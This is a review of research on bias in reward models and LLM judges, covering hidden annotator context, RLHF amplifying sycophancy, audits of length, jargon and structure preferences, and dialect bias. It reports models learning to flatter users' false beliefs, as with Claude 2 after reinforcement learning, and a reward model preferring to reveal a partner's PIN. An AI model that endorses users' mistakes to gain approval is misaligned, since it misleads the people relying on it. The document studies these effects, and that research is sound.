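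More varied pairs help up to a point. If some long answers are good and others are bad, a developer can estimate how much length adds to the chance of winning when other measured features stay the same. But that estimate doesn't show whether the extra words helped readers. More generally, many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Separating the useful part of a feature from the spurious part requires evidence from outside the labels, such as an experiment that changes only that feature, or a trusted set of correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an audit on a fixed set of answers cannot certify that a correction has removed a bias.

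Evidence from outside language modelling suggests that a model that can't tell the two kinds of feature apart can't be relied on to learn the right one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied three tasks in which reward models easily learned features that had no causal role in what people wanted, and noisy labels made them generalise even worse. Removing those features from the input fixed some of the problem. Developers of language models can't do the same with length or tone, because every answer has both.

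### Annotators who differ in unrecorded ways

Real annotators differ in their length bonus. One checks facts and another skims, but the dataset usually records only which answer each chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the labels but isn't available to the reward model. They asked what a single reward model learns from a mixture of people whose differences are hidden.

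They prove that, given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating each of the others. Borda count rewards an answer for winning often and takes little account of how much each win matters to the person who chose.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users giving feedback are well off and find the information a minor nuisance, worth −1 to each, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. Mentioning the grant is worth +1.2 per user on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it below an answer that leaves it out.

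Annotators who know more than their colleagues can also be outvoted. If one annotator in five looks up a claim about lightning and the other four judge it by its confident tone, all five labels count equally, and the reward model learns the judgment of the four.

Hidden context, meaning influences on the labels that go unrecorded, is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds the same kind of random error to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Misclicks by tired labelers might meet this condition, but a bias toward confident answers doesn't, because it affects some answers more than others.

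They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. A model fitted to numerical ratings would recover the average, which is an argument for having annotators score answers rather than compare them. But this assumes that all annotators use the scale in the same way, and the inconsistent annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied did not even agree with themselves.

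Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. For half the pairs, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole collection gets no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

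They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the labels. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when all were about harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The method had detected the mixture without any information about it. But it detects disagreement, so it would miss a bias that all annotators share. If they all favor long answers equally, for example, the range of scores doesn't widen.

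### From a biased reward to a sycophantic model

Developers often train a model to get higher scores from a reward model, a form of preference tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This can amplify a bias, but much more gradually than thresholding does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this process mathematically for sycophancy. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and mark each possible answer 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't.

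They begin with the training step and take the reward as given. The developer wants high rewards but doesn't want the model to stray too far from its original behaviour, so the training objective includes a penalty for straying. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps its old probability except that high-scoring answers gain weight and low-scoring ones lose it. It follows that

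change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, written Cov, is taken over the answers the original model would give, and is positive if agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than others. By the covariance theorem, training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when this covariance is positive.

Suppose a model endorses the false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores every endorsement 0.2 higher than every correction. With β at 5, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, which raises the rate of endorsement from 30% to 54%. With β at 10, it rises to 76%. A model that never endorsed false beliefs would be unaffected, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

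Small biases in labels can therefore have large effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if annotators' preference for one kind of answer moves from 50% to 53%, the gap in rewards shifts by about 0.12. With β at 10, that would raise an answer's chance against its rival from 50% to 77%. These figures are illustrative, but *BA-DPO* reports a comparable jump in an experiment. Its simulated annotators had an average bias of about 1.0 toward certain signatures, enough for an answer with a favoured signature to win roughly 70% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. After preference tuning, a model that had used the favoured signature half the time used it 96% of the time.

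Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. An answer's weight depends on its rank. With N at 4, the median answer gets half its original weight and the highest-scoring answer gets four times its own. Larger values of N concentrate the choice further among the top scorers, so if flattering answers are overrepresented there, selection makes flattery more common.

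When optimization for reward is weak, amplification depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if the gap is positive.

Stronger training pressure can reverse the direction of the effect, because a few very high-scoring answers begin to dominate. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in twenty corrections scores 10 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so gentle training with β at 0.1 increases sycophancy. With β at 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections gain so much weight that training reduces it instead. Likewise, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make strong training increase sycophancy where gentle training would reduce it.

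### Why a majority of biased choices is not enough

Training only reweights answers by their reward, so the next question is when biased labels produce a positive reward gap. Comparing two flattering answers, or two corrections, doesn't show whether annotators prefer flattery to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the log-odds that annotators choose the flattering answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

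The gap can be negative even when annotators choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose ten agreeing answers each compete with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of labels, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of labels overall. But the log-odds are about 0.4 for each of the nine and about −4.6 for the tenth, which gives an average of about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average score than the correction.

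A reward model needs a much larger gap in scores to fit a 99% defeat than a 60% win, so a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any majority short of unanimity, one can construct a case where that majority of preferences favours agreement but the learned reward favours correction. By symmetry, annotators could choose the correction most of the time and still produce a reward that favours agreement, provided that a few flattering answers win almost every time. How often annotators prefer the sycophantic answer is therefore an unreliable predictor of what a reward model will learn.

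The equality no longer holds if no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' preferences, as when people prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 1 percentage point on average, the statistic has to exceed about 0.11 to guarantee a positive gap. If the average error is 5 points, it has to exceed about 0.56, a stronger lean than most of the human preferences in the worked example.

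As a remedy, they propose lowering the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief by just enough to stop training from making endorsement more common. In the example with the constant gap of 0.2, the penalty would be 0.2 and the model would go on endorsing false beliefs 30% of the time. They prove that this penalty disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. They haven't tested the remedy, which depends on software that can reliably detect both the false belief and the endorsement.

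The theorems that link labels to rewards assume unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to learn any pattern in them. The training formula assumes that the developer finds the exact best solution. Under these assumptions, the labels determine the difference in score between any two answers to a question, so the reward model's pretraining has no effect. A real reward model is trained on labels for a tiny fraction of possible pairs and has to extrapolate to the rest. The two reward models that preferred "Love" and "Freedom" were trained on the same preference data, which suggests that pretraining affects how reward models extrapolate.

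### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues (2024) and added pressure in one of two ways. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

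For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. Their developers had trained them on human comparisons rather than on model-written labels.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, which would encourage sycophancy. This happened slightly more often after the question "Are you sure?" than after a suggested answer, and the larger reward models were no better than the small ones.

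They next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, had a different language model answer them without the special instructions, and let the reward model pick the best of N answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less sycophantic on the other prompts. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

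This supports the amplification half of the theory. The best-of-N result isn't very surprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but it does show that a tilt measured on answers written to specification carries over to answers that a model gives naturally.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about where the tilt came from. Shapira and colleagues never calculated the mixed-pair statistic on the reward models' training labels, so they can't say whether those labels favoured agreement. The reward models could have acquired the tilt in pretraining. The tilt may also partly reflect a preference for certain tones or lengths, which the experiment did not control for. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound more encouraging and less hedged than one written to correct them. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such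 as one that asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

A judge can even learn to reward agreement from its instructions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small language model using judges prompted with these criteria, and compared it with models trained under criteria favouring the opposite of each value.

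After 10 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points, and it was positive for all 20 values. This difference is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the steady growth is what we would expect from the covariance theorem, and it occurred without any new human labels.

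### People who label answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why annotators would prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief. Annotators may like answers that seem supportive or spare the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the belief. Or they may share it, so the sycophantic answer looks correct to them.

The second explanation suggests that labels from people judging answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent annotators. People who write a question are especially likely to hold the belief it reveals, while a stranger may not. If this is right, a developer could reduce sycophancy just by having someone other than the question's writer label the answers.

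Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from the other half of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work, where they examined three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. For HH-RLHF, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

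A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claims | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
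| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

People chose agreeable answers more often in all three collections, but much of this was agreement with users who were right. Preferred answers were only about 2 points more likely to agree inappropriately in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and the difference in Community Alignment was close to zero. The grading was also rough, as three grading models often gave different results for which of two answers was more agreeable, although the overall margin was positive in every collection with all three.

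The bottom row fits the conjecture well, because voters in Chatbot Arena, who had asked the questions themselves, strongly favoured answers that went along with their invalid moral claims. The top row fits it less well, because HH-RLHF has a slightly higher margin than Chatbot Arena even though its crowdworkers were only playing the user. The collections also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of authorship. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims and more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. Annotators' backgrounds matter as well. Among Americans in Community Alignment, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1, though from only 375 comparisons.

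These margins also count wins without measuring how decisive they were, so we can't infer from them which way a reward model trained on the same labels would lean. To test this directly, researchers could have the people who asked the questions and a group of strangers label the same answers, then train one reward model on each set of labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined existing labels without training a model on them, so this part of the conjecture remains untested.

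## Audits that compare trained judges with their training labels

Audits have so far found biases in judges more easily than they have found matching biases in the human labels behind them.

### Sycophancy in labels and in a reward model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early audit, Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to see which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

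The researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 as the judge. Anthropic had trained it partly on these labels and partly on model-written labels about harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. The reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time.

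That comparison was uneven because the agreeing answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the tested reward model usually scored it higher. Even then, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

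Crowdworkers who weren't allowed to look anything up showed a similar pattern. They mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model may have learned this weakness from labels like theirs, or a plausible falsehood may fool people and models independently.

The reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it picked the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback toward what users wanted to hear. The model was already sycophantic when this training began, so Sharma and colleagues suspect that pretraining and earlier fine-tuning also contributed.

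Later work weakens the case that the labels were the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined HH-RLHF labels and found that when crowdworkers preferred an answer that agreed with the user, the user was often right. Crowdworkers also favoured agreeable answers by 12.5 points when little was at stake, but by 2.9 points when a lot was. The margin was 14.7 points on contested moral questions, however, where a good answer would often be more balanced.

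Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that annotators can reward agreement for good reasons, and their labels can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. A judge could therefore become sycophantic even though its annotators were not. Newer data from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, raise the same possibility. Its report on more than 100,000 human comparisons, *The State of HUMAINE*, finds that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but concludes that the pooled labels still teach sycophancy.

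### Length in labels and in reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did a similar audit for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three sets of preferences, only one of which came from hired annotators. In that set, WebGPT, the annotators compared long answers to general questions. The Stack preferences came from votes by visitors to technical question-and-answer sites. For RLCD, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for good answers and another under a prompt for bad ones, and the first was automatically labeled as preferred.

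They measured how often the longer answer won in each set, then had the reward model score eight new answers to the same question and calculated the correlation between score and length. The last column below shows that correlation converted into a rate, assuming that scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution.

| Preference data | Longer answer won | Correlation of length and reward | Implied rate at which the reward model picks the longer answer |
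|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | about 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | about 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | about 73% |

All three reward models favored longer responses more strongly than their training data did. Thresholding would produce some of this difference, since a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response turns a slight preference into a frequent one. But it doesn't explain why the reward model with the strongest preference for length was trained on the data with the weakest.

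Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking how the reward models scored each training pair over time. On most pairs, the winner's and loser's scores stayed close, so the models were learning little. They made confident predictions mainly where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where it had lost. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and the WebGPT data may have offered few others, since the reward model trained on that data predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices.

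They also removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and reward disappeared for WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09), which is good evidence that the imbalance in the data had caused it. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy also fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, however, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the lengths does not remove other features that go with length, so a reward model may still favour long answers.

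Preference tuning then passed the length bias on to the tuned model. A model trained with the WebGPT reward model went from about 100 tokens per answer to 230. Its average reward rose, but only 2% of the increase remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

### Testing five features separately

The audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues covers more features and adds new human votes. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

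Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. Such pairs are hard to make because a model asked to add flattery to an answer may also fix a clumsy sentence or drop a caveat. If a judge then prefers the flattering version to the original, the flattery may not be the reason. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to take it out again. The judges compared only the two rewritten versions, so any general polish from rewriting should appear in both and roughly cancel out.

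Double rewriting cannot remove changes that always come with a feature. In the one vagueness example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific answer is ordinary prose, so a judge biased toward structure might prefer the vague answer because of its format. For the structure pairs, their appendix gives an instruction to remove agreeable language instead of lists. This is presumably a copying error, but the instruction they actually used is unknown.

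Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon were short ones from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where readers need specifics.

Three people voted on each pair, choosing either one answer or a tie, and the majority decided. Most voters were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. These researchers had designed the test and presumably knew which kind of answer they considered worse.

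Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the exaggerated version:

skew = (number of pairs where r(exaggerated) > r(plain)) / N

Here r is the judge's score and N is the number of pairs. Prompted judges don't give scores in this test, so for them the formula counts choices. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the judge and the human majority choose differently:

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |judge's choice − majority's choice|

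Choosing the exaggerated version counts as 1, and choosing the plain one counts as 0. A judge and a human majority can have the same skew and still disagree on many pairs. If each picks the exaggerated version in six pairs out of ten, they could disagree on as many as eight of the ten.

### What the reward models and people chose

On average, the reward models chose differently from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority picked the exaggerated version. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all three voters agreed, calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report after leaving out ties and three-way splits.

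| Exaggerated feature | Reward models' skew | How often people chose the same version | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 42% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 57% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's rate | About 50% | 22% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for structured answers, which people also preferred. The models' choices matched people's most closely on this feature, with a miscalibration of only about 13% to 15%. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure bias by comparing judges with people, so by their standard this preference is hardly a bias, though people and reward models may share a bias.

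Jargon shows the reverse. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they did not favor it overall, but they count as biased because people chose it much less often. If the models and people had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so for jargon the models' choices did not help predict which answer people would prefer.

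People may like detail but dislike padding, which would explain why they disliked the longer versions here while annotators in the other experiments preferred long answers. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly adds padding. The reward models chose the padded version 60% of the time, so they seem worse than people at distinguishing padding from detail.

Individual votes on length and sycophancy were very noisy. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25% of pairs, or somewhat fewer if they sometimes declared a tie, and the real voters were unanimous no more often than this on either feature. Their overall preference against padding is still clear, since the majority rejected the longer version in about two thirds of pairs. But the majority's choice on any one pair may be little more than chance, and no judge can reliably predict random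 choices. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% on sycophancy may therefore come largely from noise in the human votes.

### Whether the reward models copied their labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to connect these preferences with the training data. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it alone was structured, and 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between each feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They conclude that the features are nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, and that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data.

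A judge that simply magnified a human dislike would have a larger negative correlation than the human voters, but the judges' average correlation is positive. The −0.12 also comes from new voters looking at rewritten answers, while a reward model can only reproduce the labels it learned from. Averaging also hides that people strongly preferred structured answers and strongly disliked jargon.

The features suggest different explanations. Inheritance best fits the preference for structure, since the training labels, the reward models and the new voters all favoured it. Thresholding could account for much of the apparent amplification from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models. Training pairs differ in many ways, so a well-structured answer can lose because it is wrong. The rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure, so a small bonus for it can decide nearly every case.

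A winning rate of 65.5% corresponds to a lead of 0.64 in Bradley-Terry score. If a reward model has learned exactly that bonus, and the other differences between two rewritten answers change the score gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will pick the structured version 90% of the time. The 0.5 is invented, but this rough calculation shows that a reward model can reach 89.5% with a bonus no larger than the one implied by the 65.5% rate.

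On jargon, the reward models were closer to their training labels than to the new voters. The labels slightly favoured jargon, the reward models were nearly neutral, and the voters clearly disliked it. The reward models may have learned to tolerate jargon because the labels did not penalise it. Jargon could also have appeared in better answers in the training data, in which case the labels were reasonable and the reward models learned the wrong thing from them.

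The reward models' preference for long and vague answers is harder to explain as copying from the labels. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, the training labels had about the same correlations with these features as the new voters' choices. Since the new voters tended to reject padded answers, the training labels probably didn't favour length either, but the reward models did. The models may have learned to reward thoroughness and scored padding as if it were thoroughness, or the preference may have come from an earlier stage of training.

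The biases may have come from an earlier stage of training. Liu and colleagues built the two largest reward models on versions of Llama and Gemma that had already gone through alignment training. The other two use a method that preserves more of the original model's language ability, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also preserve more of its biases.

### Who chose the winning answers

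Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the 65.5% and 54.4% as choices by human annotators, but models picked most of the winning responses in the Skywork collection. The audited reward models used a second version of the collection. Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM from this version because the pairs' prompts overlapped with a test set. The removal lowered the share of pairs labelled by models only slightly, from 83% to about 82%.

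HelpSteer2, the only part clearly labelled by people, makes up about 9% of the second version. If Bharadwaj and colleagues drew their 2,500 pairs at random, only about 235 would have human labels, and fewer would also pair a structured answer with an unstructured one. The remaining 9% or so is WildGuardMix, for which Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to check most of the labels.

The preference for structure in the training data therefore comes mostly from ArmoRM. It may be sensible, because half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are maths problems, where a numbered solution can be easier to follow and check. ArmoRM could have learned this preference from people, but an audit of its output cannot show that.

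Liu and colleagues used a reward model to filter one part of the collection. After training on the full set of difficult WildGuardMix pairs made their reward model worse at general tasks, they kept only the pairs that an earlier version had classified correctly. When later reward models agree with these labels, it is partly because an earlier reward model selected them.

This undermines the claim that the reward models learned their preferences from human annotators. Running the same audit on a collection labelled entirely by people would test that claim better. The finding that the reward models and people choose differently is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on who labelled the training data.

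### Prompted judges and sycophancy

The four reward models chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did, although sycophancy is often the first example given of a bias that comes from human feedback. The three prompted judges chose agreeable answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and also preferred vague answers much more often than people did.

The Skywork labels can't account for this, because nothing suggests that the prompted judges were trained on them. Outsiders can't compare these judges with their training labels, as they can with the reward models, because they don't have the preference data the developers used. The judges' difference from people also doesn't necessarily show a preference for falsehood. The questions were matters of opinion, and GPT-4o was told to make the answers more agreeable without going over the top, so some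 of the exaggerated versions may just have been more polite. All three judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A reward model can learn to favour sycophancy even when a language model supplies all its labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences expressed by Google's Gemma when guided by Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. No human labelled the data, so any human influence must have been indirect, for example through Gemma's preference tuning.

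### African American Language in reward models

The features so far can all be defended to some extent as matters of taste, but it is harder to defend a judge that marks down an answer because of the writer's dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with Standard American English, which they call White Mainstream English.

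The researchers started with 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each containing a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They then used two sets of rules to translate the text into African American Language. The first changed the grammar, for instance by turning "What is identity theft?" into "What identity theft?", and the second changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had helped validate both sets.

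All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some of the mistakes were serious. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred the answer "1234" after translation.

Next, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the same answer in African American Language and in mainstream English. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in scores divided by their spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, with effects from 0.44 to 1.03. The reward models also scored mainstream answers higher when the prompt was in African American Language, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. A chatbot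 trained on these rewards would tend to reply in mainstream English whichever variety the user wrote in.

However, the translations may exaggerate the bias. In an earlier validation, speakers of the dialect gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some translations look more like typing errors than dialect, such as "uploat" for "upload" and "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." A reward model that penalises misspellings would score these answers lower even if it had no bias against the dialect.

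The results on text written by people support this concern. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 passages in African American Language, mostly tweets, each paired with a human-written mainstream version. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language. This test is limited too, because the passages had no prompts and tweets are unlike the answers that reward models usually score. Still, the evidence for a general bias against the dialect is much weaker than the first set of results suggests.

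Mire and colleagues also examined the training data, but they measured how much African American Language it contained rather than how annotators treated the dialect. They ran a dialect classifier on the public training data of 13 reward models. Average scores for African American Language ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written passages in the dialect. The reward models had therefore seen very little of it, which could explain their lower accuracy even if no annotator had rated it lower.

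To trace the bias to the labels, researchers would have to show that annotators rejected answers for being in the dialect. This is plausible, since earlier research found that people's racial attitudes affect which language they label as toxic. But most preference datasets come with little public information about their annotators (PRISM is a notable exception), so researchers usually can't check whether annotators who speak the dialect judged it differently from those who don't. Knowing the annotators' backgrounds also isn't enough if the data contain hardly any pairs in which the dialect could have affected the choice.

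Human annotators can't be the direct source of bias in some of these reward models. Mire and colleagues list two whose preference data came only from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Both scored answers translated into African American Language lower than the mainstream English ones, with effects of 0.48 and 0.93. On the human-written passages, one clearly favoured African American Language and the other had no significant preference.

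## Controlled comparisons: does the bias come from labels, pretraining or tuning?

An audit of a finished judge rarely shows whether a preference came from its labels or from the language model it was built on. To separate the two, some researchers have trained different language models on the same labels, and others have added a known bias to the labels while keeping the model fixed. Following one model through its training also helps, because it shows when a bias appears.

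### Same labels, different base models

The reward models that favoured "Love" and "Freedom" are part of a wider pattern. Christian and colleagues took ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, and had them score single words as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the greatest thing ever, in various wordings, and half asked for the worst. The words came from a dictionary in which psychologists marked terms for agency, such as success and freedom, and terms for communion, such as love and family.

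The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Christian and colleagues also looked at the ten highest-scoring words in the vocabulary that the two families share. These included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

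These ten reward models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and had it score its entire vocabulary. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and then narrowed. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred response in most of these pairs, but that doesn't weaken the test, because both reward models learned from the same choices.

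The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more training data. When Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. Human-labelled datasets are often smaller than that; *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, has less than half as many pairs.

Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not close even at 100,000 pairs, the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method may preserve more of the original model's biases, though nobody has tested this separately.

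This may not be a pretraining effect, because Christian and colleagues started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already tuned to follow instructions. If that tuning used human preferences, the difference might come from the two companies' annotators. The main evidence against this is that the purely pretrained versions already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words.

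Christian and colleagues also measured the difference between the two families without training a reward model at all. Reinforcement learning multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(β × reward). Running this formula backwards, one can compare the probabilities that two models give to a word and calculate the reward that would turn one model into the other. Very rare words distort the comparison, because a tiny probability divided by an even tinier one can be huge, so the researchers weighted each word by how likely the models were to use it:

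score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. A word scores highly if q is large and much larger than p. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger model from the same family is unlikely to remove it.

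### Swapping the instruction data

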